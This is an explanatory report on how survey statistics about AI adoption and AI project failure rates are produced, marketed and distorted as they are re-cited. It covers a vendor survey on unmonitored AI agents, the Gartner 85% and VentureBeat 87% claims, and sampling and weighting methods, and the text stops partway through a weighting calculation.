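# How industry survey statistics about AI adoption and risk are produced and spread

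## Where figures about AI use and AI risk come from

Most statistics about artificial intelligence in business come from surveys. A company, research group or government office asks people about AI in their workplace and publishes the answers as percentages. The best-known figures cover adoption (the share of firms or workers that use AI) and risk (the share that have had a security incident, or fear one). Journalists repeat these figures, executives put them in presentations and officials cite them to support policy. The organizations that run these surveys have different purposes and methods, and their results can vary widely.

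Estimates of AI adoption in late 2025 varied widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, compares several American surveys. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the US Census Bureau sends to businesses every two weeks, gave an adoption rate of about 18% in December. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions executives, gave about 78% in November. *AI at work but not at scale*, which reports on a worldwide survey by the consultancy McKinsey, puts the 2025 figure at 88% of respondents.

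None of the three figures is a mistake, but they count different things among different people. Later sections explain the gap by looking at who answered, what the producers asked and how they weighted the answers. The 18% and the 78% both come from public institutions, so the gap can't be explained by officials being more careful than companies. Earlier surveys also differed widely. Allen cites work by Crane, Green and Soto, who compared 16 surveys and found rates of AI use at work from about 5% to 40% in mid-2024.

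### Who produces the figures

Four kinds of organisation produce most of these numbers, and they earn their money in different ways.

Analyst firms, such as Gartner and IDC, sell research and advice about technology markets, largely by subscription. Their clients include companies that buy software and companies that make it. The firms publish market sizes, predictions and rankings of suppliers, and the few numbers they give away advertise their paid research.

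Consultancies earn their fees from projects, and they usually give their surveys away to show potential clients that they know the subject. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's latest survey, and its two lead authors are also leaders of QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI business. On the risk side, EY, which advises companies on cybersecurity, surveyed 500 senior security leaders for *Cybersecurity leaders investing in AI and agentic defenses* (2026).

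Vendors pay for surveys as marketing, and sometimes another organization publishes the results. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, published *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), but the security vendor Token Security commissioned the survey.

Statistical offices and central banks are publicly funded, publish their methods and have nothing to sell, but they are often slow. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* describes the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey, which covers 300,000 to 850,000 businesses and uses rigorously tested questions. In the 2023 edition, the Bureau asked about AI use from 2020 to 2022, and it released the results in autumn 2024. Academics and think tanks also run surveys, which are usually smaller and quicker.

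Some figures come from usage data rather than surveys. Payment records show which firms buy AI tools, and AI companies' logs show how often customers use them. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* summarises a 2024 study by Zink and colleagues of bills sent to Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Billing for one AI program that helps diagnose heart disease grew more than 11 times between 2018 and 2022. Only 17% of the hospitals that performed the relevant scan had adopted the program, so the growth began from a small base.

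Usage logs and payment records do not depend on people's memory or their idea of what AI is. Gallup and Telescope found in late 2024 that about 99% of Americans used a product with AI features every week, but only 36% realised that such products use AI. However, a log or payment file covers only one company's customers, who may not be representative, and a payment does not prove that somebody uses the tool. The companies that hold the records also often have something to sell.

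### Following one vendor survey

In February 2026, Gravitee (2026) announced that large firms in the United States and Britain had deployed 3 million AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to the company, nobody actively monitored or secured 47% of them, and 88% of firms had experienced or suspected a security or privacy incident involving an agent in the previous twelve months. The announcement drew on an ordinary vendor survey, and enough information is public to trace how the survey was produced from start to finish.

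Gravitee's study of AI agents began with a marketing aim. The company sells software for managing APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data and instructions. In January 2026 it launched a version for controlling AI agents, which sells better if buyers see unsupervised agents as a problem. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) includes an email from Gravitee's chief executive, Rory Blundell, on what prompted the study. He wrote that the "working hypothesis" was that businesses had not caught up with governing their agents, and that "the research validates that."

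Gravitee then hired Opinion Matters, a polling firm that advertises its expertise in "research, PR, and marketing". This combination is common because many pollsters sell PR surveys, a standard product designed to get press coverage. Drive Research, an American firm, suggests a minimum budget of $8,000 to $40,000 and delivers data in 24 to 72 hours. YouGov offers results in as little as 24 hours. Pollfish's *Ultimate Guide to Custom PR Surveys* quotes 1 to 24 hours for customers who run the survey themselves.

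Survey firms set sample sizes by convention. Talker Research's standard survey has about 20 questions and 2,000 American respondents. OnePoll's *PR & news surveys* offers a sample of 2,000 British adults, a number the firm calls "publisher proof". Drive Research regards 1,000 responses as the gold standard but accepts fewer for business audiences, such as chief technology officers, because they are harder to find than adults in general.

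The respondents usually come from an opt-in panel, made up of people who have signed up to answer surveys, mostly for payment. OnePoll defines a PR survey as online research with "a panel of opted-in respondents". New members fill in a profile. According to the Reuters Institute's *YouGov research methods*, YouGov can then invite a group that matches the population on age, gender and region. For a business survey, the important profile entries are job title and firm size.

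Gravitee's December 2025 survey had 750 respondents, 500 in the United States and 250 in Britain. They held posts such as chief information officer, vice president of engineering or head of platform at firms with 250 or more employees. These details come from the method note in Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*. The note does not specify where Opinion Matters found the respondents or how many people declined to take part. The respondents probably came from an opt-in panel.

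The client's aim influences the questionnaire most. OnePoll tells customers to "work backward" from a story. The agency Babel PR recommends imagining the perfect press release headline and then developing questions that could produce it. Drive Research's *The What, How, and Why of Research-Based Content* gives much the same advice, and suggests keeping secondary headlines in reserve in case the results disappoint.

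The pollsters do set limits. OnePoll warns customers not to lead respondents towards an answer. In *Why great PR research starts long before the data comes in*, Elmer (2026), an account director at the polling firm Censuswide, asks for balanced wording, a full range of answers and no forced conclusion. These sensible rules probably prevent the worst abuses, but the client still chooses the subject, so even a neutrally worded questionnaire about unmonitored agents will produce figures about unmonitored agents.

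Once the answers are in, somebody has to pick the headline. Elmer describes two ways to make a small number bigger. If 5% of respondents say they never do something, then 95% do it to some extent. And 10% of a sample, projected onto a whole country, may be millions of people. Gravitee's 3 million is a projection of this second sort, and CSO Online published the ingredients. The average respondent's firm had 36.9 agents. Government estimates put the number of businesses with at least 250 employees at 77,000 in the United States and 8,250 in Britain. The sum is then

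(77,000 + 8,250) × 36.9 ≈ 3.15 million agents.

Gravitee's figure of 1.5 million AI agents at risk of "going rogue" is an estimate. It is 47% of an estimated total, which is accurate only if the 750 respondents' firms are typical of all 85,250 firms. The 47% is the average share of agents that are unmonitored. CSO Online, however, gave that share as 53%. Since the two percentages add up to 100, someone may have swapped the monitored and unmonitored shares, but this is a guess.

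The last step is the press release. Drive Research writes a "headline-driven" one for its clients and sends it to 100,000 media outlets. OnePoll's sister agency, 72Point, places stories in the press and counted 60,085 pieces of coverage from 882 stories in 2022, or about 68 per story. Talker Research now also advertises that press coverage of a survey makes AI search tools more likely to cite the client.

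Gravitee's figures ran in the trade press, including IT Brief UK, which added a note on how Opinion Matters had done the survey. In March the company issued the healthcare release, a second story based on the same 750 people. Pollfish recommends this approach of looking for a striking result in a subgroup when the overall numbers are dull. Gravitee cited the figure of nearly 3 million agents again when it announced its AI Gateway, a product for governing agents.

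### Measurements, estimates, forecasts and opinions

Gravitee repeated its survey in June 2026, again with 750 respondents. Mitchell (2026), in *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns*, wrote that the respondents had reported 7,239,650 agents. That would be about 9,650 agents per respondent, compared with an average of 36.9 half a year earlier. The number is almost certainly another projection onto all large firms, but because it is given to the last digit, a reader could easily mistake it for a count. Figures about AI fall into four types, and many of the errors described in later sections come from mistaking one type for another.

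A measurement records something that has happened. For example, the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) puts the 2025 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $412 billion, which anyone can check against the companies' accounts. The total still depends on the definition of capital spending, which here excludes leases.

Gravitee's 3 million agents and the Census Bureau's 18% are both estimates, meaning inferences from a part to a whole that nobody has counted. Gravitee's estimate relies on more assumptions because the company multiplied an average from a small group by a number from elsewhere, whereas the Bureau draws its businesses from a near-complete national list.

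Some figures are forecasts. Info-Tech Research Group, an analyst firm, told CSO Online that the world would have more AI agents than human employees by 2028. Forecasts can be checked later, and McKinsey checked one from its own 2025 survey, in which 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 14% reported a decline to which AI had contributed.

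Some survey figures record opinions, meaning what respondents think or feel. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* reports that 92% of security leaders are concerned about the use of AI agents across their workforce. The figure may well record their concern accurately, even though Darktrace sells AI security software, but it is not evidence of how often agents cause harm.

One survey question can mix events with suspicions. Gravitee's 88% covers firms that "experienced or suspected" an incident, so the reader cannot separate the two groups. The headline of the healthcare release left out the suspicions and described agents as "blamed for security incidents".

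### Some survey vocabulary

The Brookings survey of June 2025 illustrates a few technical terms used throughout this report. The *population* is the group that a figure describes, here all adults in the United States. The *sample* is the part of the population that the researchers question. Brookings received answers from 1,163 adults, whom the research organisation NORC chose from its own panel. NORC selects households for that panel, mainly from address lists, and approaches them by post, by telephone and in person. People cannot volunteer to join.

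The *response rate* is the share of the people approached who answer. NORC recruits 24.4% of households, 82% of those stay on the panel, and between 20% and 70% of members take part in any given survey. Multiplied together, these rates mean that roughly 4% to 14% of the original selection ends up in the results. Official surveys do not always have higher rates, and Goldschlag gives 10% to 15% for the BTOS. A low rate can bias the results when the people who answer differ from those who don't, for instance if firms that use AI are more willing to fill in a form about it. Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for an opt-in panel, because the number of people who saw the invitation to join and ignored it is unknown.

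A percentage is a share of a group, called its *denominator*. Brookings found that 57% of adults used generative AI (the kind that produces text or images on request) for personal purposes, and that 74% of those users searched or browsed the web with it. The denominator for the 74% is personal users. With all adults as the denominator, the figure is 42%.

The *margin of error* is how far a random sample's result is likely to be from the true figure by chance alone. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. When p is near one half, the margin is roughly 3 percentage points either way for the 1,163 adults and 8 points for the 147 health care workers among them. Talker Research will report on a subgroup of 80 people, for which the margin is 11 points. Weighting the answers usually widens these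 margins somewhat.

The formula assumes that the respondents are a random sample. Pollsters often apply it to opt-in panels too, but it does not account for the larger concern that people who join panels may differ from people who do not. Surveying more panel members does not correct for such differences.

### What industry surveys do well

The most obvious merit of industry surveys is speed. Gravitee's respondents answered in December, and the results were out in early February. McKinsey closed its 2026 survey on 8 June and published in August. By contrast, the Census Bureau planned a question on AI spending for the 2025 edition of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey, but by mid-2026 it had released only the 2023 data. The BTOS is an exception. It publishes new results every two weeks, so industry surveys have less of an advantage in speed than they used to in measuring whether firms use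 AI.

McKinsey's survey is much stronger than the BTOS on newer subjects. The core questions of the BTOS cover little more than whether a business uses AI and whether it expects to, though longer supplements are added from time to time. Tinkoff and colleagues reported that 40% of McKinsey's respondents at large organisations were scaling up AI agents, against 22% at smaller ones. About 20% said their use of AI had been held back by operating costs, including the cost of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. And 32% said their organisation had decided against buying a piece of software because it could build its own with AI coding tools. These percentages describe McKinsey's respondents and may not hold for firms in general, but there were few official figures on token costs in the summer of 2026.

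A commercial motive does not always make survey results more flattering. McKinsey sells advice on AI, yet it reported that the share of respondents who saw any effect on operating profit had stayed at about 37% for a year. It also reported how far the previous year's expectations of job cuts had exceeded the actual cuts, and checked the comparison using the 552 people who had answered in both years. Academic surveys also have some of the advantages of speed and flexibility, but their samples are small and their questions are less thoroughly tested. Goldschlag adds that these surveys can give official agencies a reason to add their own questions.

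## Tracing a figure to its source: the claim that most AI projects fail

Gravitee's survey was easy to trace because the figures were only a few months old and still carried the company's name. Many statistics about AI are older and have been repeated by more writers. One of the best known is the claim that 85% of AI projects fail. Writers usually credit it to Gartner, which did publish an 85% figure, but that figure was a prediction about something other than failure.

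The documents through which a figure has passed form a citation chain. Anyone can follow a chain back in four steps:

1. Copy the exact wording, including the group that the percentage describes, the verb, the tense, the date and any source the writer names.
2. Open that source, find the figure in it, and look for the source behind that.
3. Stop at the first document with data, meaning one that explains who counted what, or who asked whom. If no such document turns up, note where the chain ends.
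4. Line up the wordings by date and mark each change.

People tend to copy a number exactly but paraphrase the words around it, so comparing the wordings reveals most mistakes.

### From "erroneous outcomes" to "fail"

The 85% figure traces back to a press release that Gartner (2018) issued on 13 February 2018. The release reported on a survey of chief information officers and gave four lessons for companies starting out with AI. In the lesson on skills, Gartner predicted that 85% of AI projects up to 2022 would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams in charge. The release gives no data or method for the prediction, though Gartner offered its clients a fuller report.

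An erroneous outcome is different from a failed project. If a bank's AI system wrongly rejects some loan applicants because of bias in its training data, the bank may still make money from the system and consider it a success. A project that a company cancels before launch has failed without producing any outcomes. So even if Gartner's prediction had come true exactly, the project failure rate could have been well above or below 85%.

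There was also little to measure in early 2018, when only 4% of the CIOs in Gartner's survey had implemented AI. But the prediction comes straight after the survey finding that 53% of organisations rated their ability to exploit data as "limited", so a hurried reader could easily mistake the prediction for a finding too.

At least one early copy, Engineering News' *CIOs plan to implement AI, but should focus on learning*, appeared the next day and kept Gartner's wording almost intact. In late 2018, Kidd wrote in *Why does Gartner predict up to 85% of AI projects*, a post on the blog of the software company BMC, that 85% of AI projects "won't deliver for CIOs", and calculated that only three in 20 would succeed. Both of Kidd's references are news articles, so the prediction probably reached BMC through the press.

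Kidd still treated the figure as a forecast. Microsoft's *From Idea to Value*, from around the start of 2020, presents the 85% as something Gartner "found", though it also says that the AI use cases "will fail". Its source was a Gartner report from a series called Predicts. More recently, Dubach's *Enterprise AI Strategy* put the failure rate of AI projects in 2025–2026 at 80% to 85%. If the upper end comes from Gartner, it is still in use three years after the period the prediction covered.

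### An older 85%, about big data

The number also has a second source, which was originally about big data. In September 2015, Gartner (2015) predicted that through 2017, companies would fail to get 60% of big data projects past the pilot stage and would abandon them. Asay (2017) reported in *85% of big data projects fail, but your developers can help yours* that two years after the prediction, the Gartner analyst Nick Heudecker called it "too conservative" and put the true rate "closer to 85 percent".

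Heudecker had worked through many failed projects, so this was an informed opinion, but there is no sign that it came from a count. A few paragraphs later, Asay nevertheless described the 85% as a failure rate "that Gartner has uncovered". The same article mentions a survey by NewVantage Partners in which 80% of executives called their big data projects successful. Asay attributed the difference to executives seeing their projects more favourably than the teams who run them do. That may be true, but the article supports the executives' view with a survey and the teams' view with only one analyst's estimate.

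Heudecker made the remark in a tweet that no longer exists, according to Axryd (2019), in *Why 85% of Big Data projects fail*. Later writers therefore depend on Asay or on each other, and they altered the claim in several ways:

- The subject changed. An article on the blog of TheWAY (2019), in *Solving The Last Mile Problem For Data Science Project Success*, applied both percentages to "data science projects" and then brought in AI.
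- The number grew slightly. Curated SQL's *Reasons Data Science Projects Fail* quotes a writer who credited Heudecker with "over 85%".
- The evidence improved. Henrion, in *Why most big data analytics projects fail*, gave Heudecker's figure without a basis. In what appears to be the published version of the same article, from INFORMS (2019), a society for operations research, the 85% is the "actual failure rate based on interviews with analysts in large organizations". Asay reported no such interviews.

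A writer who gives only "Gartner" and "85%" could mean either of the two original sources. The coincidence probably helped the number spread, because anyone who checked it would have found what looked like two separate confirmations.

Some writers have corrected the claim. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure*, a passage from a book, traces it to a loose reading of the February 2018 release, but says the original source is hard to establish. *Why do AI Projects Fail?* (2025), a post on a site for project managers, makes the same correction. In the comments, the consultant Paul Boudreau hoped that a newer Gartner forecast about AI agents would not be misread in the same way.

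### The 87% that never reach production

The claim that 87% of data science projects never reach production can be traced through fewer sources. In July 2019, VentureBeat (2019) reported on a conference panel with Deborah Leff of IBM and Chris Chapo of the clothing company Gap. The reporter asked why "only 13% of data science projects, or just one out of every 10" got into production. The article gives no source for the figure, and 13% is closer to one in eight.

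The 87% figure appears in the article in the reporter's own question and again in a paraphrase of Chapo's tips on how to avoid becoming "one of the 87%". The article quotes neither speaker giving the number, although people often describe it as a remark from the conference. Chapo or Leff may have mentioned it on stage, or the reporter may have found it elsewhere.

One possible source of the 87% figure is a 2017 survey by the consultancy Rexer Analytics, in which 13% of data scientists said their models were always deployed (put to use). The match may be a coincidence. If it is not, the 87% originally counted data scientists who did not say "always", rather than projects.

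The copies changed the claim in different ways. The Next Web's *Why 90% of machine learning models never hit the market* (2021) rounded the number up, replaced projects with models and moved VentureBeat's article from 2019 to "last year". Built In's headline, *Why Nearly 90% of Machine Learning Projects Fail*, equated not reaching production with failure. Sama, which sells data services for AI, turned the figure into a forecast by writing that 87% of AI projects "will never make it into production". Gartner's 85% changed the other way, from a forecast to a claim about existing projects.

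Clari's *How Data Science Projects Fail (and What Developers Can Do Differently)* credits the 87% to a "2023 VentureBeat Industry Report". Its next sentence cites a "2024 Gartner AI Adoption Survey" for the finding that only 20% of analytical insights deliver business outcomes. The 20% figure is almost certainly an old forecast. Vivant360 reproduces one from Gartner's predictions for 2019, which says that through 2022 "only 20% of analytic insights will deliver business outcomes". Both of Clari's sources look like recent research, and a reader could spend a long time searching for them.

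TrueFoundry's *Time killed my ML model!* (2022) lists 90%, 88%, 87% and 85% as versions of the same statistic, and its writer admits to having "no idea how someone calculated this".

### RAND's "by some estimates"

RAND, an American research institute, is a more authoritative source than a conference report, and since 2024 many writers have cited it for a failure rate of 80%. RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* examines why projects fail but does not measure how many do. The researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers and sorted their answers by cause, such as leaders who misunderstand the problem, poor data and weak infrastructure.

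The 80% figure comes from the introduction, where RAND wrote, "By some estimates, more than 80 percent of AI projects fail." RAND adds in the next sentence that this is twice the failure rate of IT projects without AI. RAND made clear that it was repeating other people's estimates, so tracing the figure further requires following RAND's reference.

A likely candidate for one of those estimates is *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?* (Kahn, 2022), an article in *Fortune*. Kahn wrote that business leaders in a "slew of recent surveys" had put the failure rate at between 83% and 92%. That range fits "more than 80 percent", but the match doesn't prove that RAND relied on the article. If it did, the figure can't be traced further, because Kahn named none of the surveys. The article profiles Arijit Sengupta, whose company Aible sells AI software and promises customers results within 30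 days or their money back.

Press reports varied in how accurately they repeated RAND's introduction. ITPro carefully attributed the figure to "research cited by RAND". *AI Apocalypse*, on a site for software developers, quoted RAND's sentence in full, but its headline said that 80% of projects "Crash and Burn". Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* presented the figure as RAND's own research and compared AI projects with technology startups instead of IT projects. The headline of TechRadar's *Doomed to fail?* added that most projects flop "within 12 months".

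Later versions of the figure include a decimal place. MyBusinessFuture's *RAND und Gartner enthüllen Produktivitätslücke* and a blog post by Whitfield both give RAND's failure rate as 80.3% and date it to 2025. MyBusinessFuture also mentions 65 "case files", which must be the 65 people RAND interviewed. Interviews about the causes of failure cannot produce a failure rate, especially one this precise.

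Whitfield also gave a dollar figure for the failures. According to the post, companies invested $684 billion in AI in 2025, and over $547 billion of it brought no documented return. The second figure is probably the total multiplied by the 80% failure rate, which gives $547.2 billion. That calculation assumes that failed projects cost as much on average as successful ones and returned nothing.

Another 80% figure comes from an October 2018 forecast, in which Gartner (2018) expected 80% of AI projects to "remain alchemy, run by wizards" through 2020. The prediction was about scarce talent, but it may have added to the impression that about four in five AI projects go wrong.

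### One survey, several failure rates

Some failure rates are based on data, but these can also differ widely. In November and December 2025, Gartner surveyed 782 leaders in infrastructure and operations, the departments that keep a company's computer systems running. Gartner (2026) published the results in April. The leaders reported that 28% of AI use cases in their departments fully succeeded and met expectations for return on investment, and that 20% failed outright.

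The remaining 52% fell between full success and outright failure. The failure rate is therefore 20% if only outright failures count, or 72% (100 − 28) if everything short of full success does. A vendor could accurately cite the lower figure and a critic the higher one.

Gartner also counted leaders instead of use cases, and found that 57% had seen at least one failure and 77% at least one success, which leaves 23% without a success. The two shares add up to 134%, so at least 34% of leaders had seen both. A company that tries ten projects will probably have at least one failure, so the 57% partly reflects how many projects each leader had started.

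The press preferred the gloomier reading. PC Gamer's headline, *Research suggests AI infrastructure projects are worth the investment less than 30%*, treats the whole middle group as not worth the money. "AI infrastructure projects" also sounds like the building of data centres, though the article correctly describes the use of AI in IT departments.

Confusion between people and projects is common in this field. In its 2023 survey, Rexer Analytics asked data scientists how often their models got deployed. Siegel, in *Survey*, who helped to write the questions, reported that 32% said their models usually did. For models meant to enable an entirely new process, the share was 22%. Okoone's *The majority of machine learning projects fail to reach production* turned the 32% into "about a third" of projects. But suppose that 32 out of 100 data scientists deploy 70% of their models and the other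 68 deploy 40%, and that all of them build the same number. The share of models deployed is then

0.32 × 0.70 + 0.68 × 0.40 ≈ 0.50.

Half of the models reach production in this example, although only a third of the data scientists say that theirs usually do.

Gartner has made the same mistake with an optimistic figure. In 2018 it surveyed 307 digital commerce organisations that were using or piloting AI, and about 70% of them described their AI projects as very or extremely successful. Gartner (2018) claimed in its headline that 70% of AI projects in digital commerce were successful.

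The research firm S&P Global is the source of a well-known 42% figure. Sneider (2026), in *The AI Failure Pattern Library*, calls it an "abandonment rate" and credits it to a survey with 1,006 respondents. Unmistakable Media's *AI Project Failure Rate Analysis* defines it as the share of companies that had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. A separate result covered the share of projects abandoned, with the average organisation scrapping 46% of its proofs of concept before production.

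A proof of concept is a small trial that companies run to find out whether an idea is worth more money, so a trial that shows it isn't has served its purpose. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* still counts such trials as failures, because its 50% refers to projects that companies abandoned after a proof of concept. The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail, which a later section examines, uses a much stricter test. Wiblin points out that a pilot had to produce a marked and sustained improvement in profit or productivity within six months to count as a success.

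The failure rate also depends on the stage at which counting starts. Executives told Gartner (2022) that on average 54% of AI projects made it from pilot to production. Unmistakable Media lists a later Gartner result of 48%, and credits the analyst firm IDC with finding that only four in 33 prototypes reach production, a failure rate of 88%. Prototypes come before pilots and usually cost less, so firms can afford to discard more of them. The same percentage appears in IBM's *Data and AI Virtual Forum*, from about 2020, which advertises a talk with the line that 88% of data science projects never get past a proof of concept.

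The table sets out what each figure counted.

| Figure | Source | What counted as failure | Share of | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Gartner, 2015 | Abandoned at the pilot stage | Big data projects | Prediction |
| 85% | Heudecker, 2017, in Asay | Not defined | Big data projects | Analyst's remark |
| 85% | Gartner, February 2018 | Erroneous outcomes due to bias | AI projects | Prediction |
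| 87% | VentureBeat, 2019 | Not reaching production | Data science projects | No source given |
| 46% | Gartner, 2022 | Not getting from pilot to production | AI projects | Survey of executives |
| Over 80% | RAND, 2024 | Depends on the estimates cited | AI projects | Other people's estimates |
| 42% | S&P Global, 2025, in Sneider | Abandoning most AI initiatives | Companies | Survey, 1,006 respondents |
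| 88% | IDC, in Unmistakable Media | Not reaching production | AI prototypes | 4 in 33 reach it |
| 20% | Gartner, April 2026 | Failing outright | AI use cases in IT operations | Survey, 782 leaders |
| 72% | Gartner, April 2026 | Anything short of full success | AI use cases in IT operations | Same survey |

IntuitionLabs' *Enterprise AI Deployment Failures and Outcomes in 2026* (2026) also attributes the spread in published failure rates to different definitions of "pilot", "deployment" and "success". Definitions are only part of the explanation, because half the rows in the table have no survey or count behind them. Executives surveyed about pilots say roughly half reach production. That is far above the 13% in VentureBeat's article, although executives may overstate their own projects' success.

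### The precedent of IT projects

RAND's comparison with ordinary IT projects also depends on the failure rate for those projects, which people have argued about for much longer. The Standish Group, an American research firm, has published its CHAOS reports on IT projects since 1994. In the first report, 16% of projects were successful, 31% were cancelled and 53% were "challenged", meaning late, over budget or short of features. As in Gartner's survey, the failure rate depends on whether the middle group counts as failures. It is 84% if those projects are included and 31% if they are not.

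Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, had a more basic objection. Standish counted a project as successful only if it kept to its original forecasts of time, cost and features. Eveleens and Verhoef argued that this measured how well a company forecasts, and that a company could improve its success rate by padding its budgets. They applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and concluded that the resulting figures were meaningless.

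Gartner's 28% has a milder form of this weakness, because a use case had to meet expectations to count as fully successful. Two leaders with identical projects will report different success rates if one of them expected more. Melanie Freeze, the Gartner research director who presented the results, said that many leaders who had a failure had expected too much, too fast.

### Why such figures last

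Writers in a hurry cite the nearest copy of a figure. Pages of collected statistics make this easy because they list a dozen percentages, with a short credit for each and little about how anyone produced them. These pages also include numbers that seem to conflict. Dubach's table lists a failure rate of 80% to 85% in one row, while another row says 48% of projects reach production. Both can be true only if well over half of the projects in production also fail, and the table has no note on this.

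High failure rates are also useful to anyone who sells a remedy. VentureBeat's article ends with advice to bring in "folks like IBM", and one of the two panellists worked for IBM. Microsoft followed its 85% figure with an offer of workshops, and Clari's post recommends training courses. Aible sponsored RTInsights' interview with Sengupta, *Why Do AI Projects Fail and How Do You Avoid That*. A leaflet by the research organisation Fraunhofer USA cites RAND's study and invites readers to become partners. These organisations had little reason to look for a lower number, though that doesn't make the figures false.

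Commercial interest is only part of the explanation, since universities and professional bodies use the figures similarly. Melbourne Business School's *Whitepaper* promises to reveal why more than 80% of data science projects fail, and UQ Business School's *Question the hype* has a similar title about AI projects. In *Why Most AI Projects Fail*, written for the Project Management Institute, Schmelzer and Walch (2024) called a rate of 70% to 80% "the shocking truth". A startling percentage makes a good opening, but the writer's main subject is usually the advice that follows, which may be sound even if the percentage is not.

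Peer review does not prevent the problem either. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009), published in the medical journal *BMJ*, mapped the citations among 242 papers about the belief that, in a certain muscle disease, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease damages patients' muscles. Authors mostly cited papers that supported the belief and neglected those that weakened it. Some also cited a hypothesis as fact, just as Gartner's prediction came to be cited as something Gartner "found".

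AI-written articles now add copies with little effort. In April 2026, almost seven years after VentureBeat's report, gentic.news' *The Graveyard of Models*, which is labelled "AI-Generated", presented the 87% as the result of a "recent investigation". Its only source is a post on the blogging site Medium, and it notes that the snippet it used did not include the method behind the figure. A few lines later it applies the figure to luxury retailers, warning that nearly nine in ten of their AI projects may be failing. A note at the end describes the text as "fact-checked" and drawn from "multiple verified sources". A search sorted by newest first would list this article well ahead of VentureBeat's, so anyone tracing an old figure should look for the earliest copy.

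## Checking who answered: samples, panels and weights

When a citation chain ends at a survey, the next step is to check who answered it. A reader needs four details: the population the figure describes, how the producer found respondents, how many of the people approached replied, and whether the percentage counts firms or workers. Statistical offices usually publish all four, but companies often give little more than the number of respondents.

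The Census Bureau's BTOS is a good example of full disclosure. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) summarises its design. The population is every American business outside farming that has employees and takes in at least $1,000, which excludes self-employed people without staff. The Bureau selects about 1.2 million businesses, splits them into six panels and surveys one panel every two weeks. Each business receives the questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year, and then the Bureau draws a new sample.

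Between November 2025 and February 2026, about 117,000 businesses replied, a response rate of around 10%. According to Allen, a typical round at the end of 2025 had about 20,000 responses. With that many responses, the margin of error on a rate of 18% is only about half a percentage point.

The 90% of businesses that did not reply are a bigger source of doubt. If none of them used AI, the true rate would be about 2%, and if all of them did, it would be about 92%. Neither extreme is plausible. The Bureau can compare the businesses that replied with those on its list by size and industry, but it cannot compare their use of AI.

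In late 2025, 10% to 11% of respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI. Even if all of those businesses used it, the adoption rate would rise only to about 29%.

### Three surveys, three populations

Allen's note for the Federal Reserve, the source of the 18% and 78% at the start of this report, compares three surveys. The main results for the end of 2025 were:

- About 18% of firms used AI, according to the BTOS. Allen averaged four rounds to smooth out fluctuations.
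- About 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, according to the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), which questions 5,000 to 6,000 people every quarter.
- About 78% of the workforce had an employer that used AI, according to the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), which had 1,032 responses from executives. For large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, the share was 54%.

All three statements can be true at once. Suppose an economy has ten firms, one with 73 workers and nine with three each, for a total of 100 workers. The large firm and one of the small ones use AI, and 41 of their 76 workers use it themselves. Then 20% of firms use AI, 41% of workers use it, and 76% of workers have an employer that uses it.

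Because of these differences, Allen recommends the BTOS as the best source for the share of American businesses that have adopted AI, the RPS for the share of the labour force that uses generative AI at work, and the SBU for a good upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools at work. The SBU figure is an upper bound because it includes every employee of a 10,000-person company even if only one department uses AI.

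The RPS also found that about 35% of workers had used generative AI for their jobs at least once in the previous week, but only 12% had used it every day. A writer describing AI as part of the daily routine should therefore quote the 12% rather than the more striking 41%.

The surveys agree much more on which industries and firms lead in AI use than on how many use it. In the BTOS, about 33% of firms in professional services and 30% in finance had adopted AI, compared with 8% in hotels and restaurants. In the RPS, the shares of workers using AI in those industries were 62%, 63% and 21%. Both the BTOS and the SBU also found the highest adoption among the largest firms. These patterns are more trustworthy than any single adoption rate because they appear in such different samples.

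Allen thinks the most important reason for the gaps between the surveys is that they sample and count different things. Allen also considers other explanations. The wording of the questions may matter (see the next section). Executives may know more about their firm's use of AI than whoever fills in the Census form. Senior leaders may now feel pressure to report that they use AI, since it suggests an efficient company.

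### Counting firms and counting workers

A firm-weighted rate counts every firm equally, while an employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its number of workers. The choice matters a lot in the United States, where nearly all firms are small but most employees work for large ones.

The table uses the size classes in Allen's note. The last column gives the share of firms in each class that use AI. The rates for the two larger classes come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rates for the two smaller classes are assumptions chosen to fit the national total and the Bureau's statement that fewer than 20% of the very smallest firms used AI.

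| Workers | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Share of BTOS responses | Share of SBU responses | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 89.6% | 38.2% | 17% (assumed) |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 14.9% | 25% (assumed) |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 3.2% | 19.5% | 32% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 2.2% | 27.4% | 37% |

To get the firm-weighted rate, multiply each class's rate by its share of firms and add up the results:

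0.95 × 17 + 0.026 × 25 + 0.015 × 32 + 0.009 × 37 ≈ 17.6%

For the employment-weighted rate, use the shares of jobs instead:

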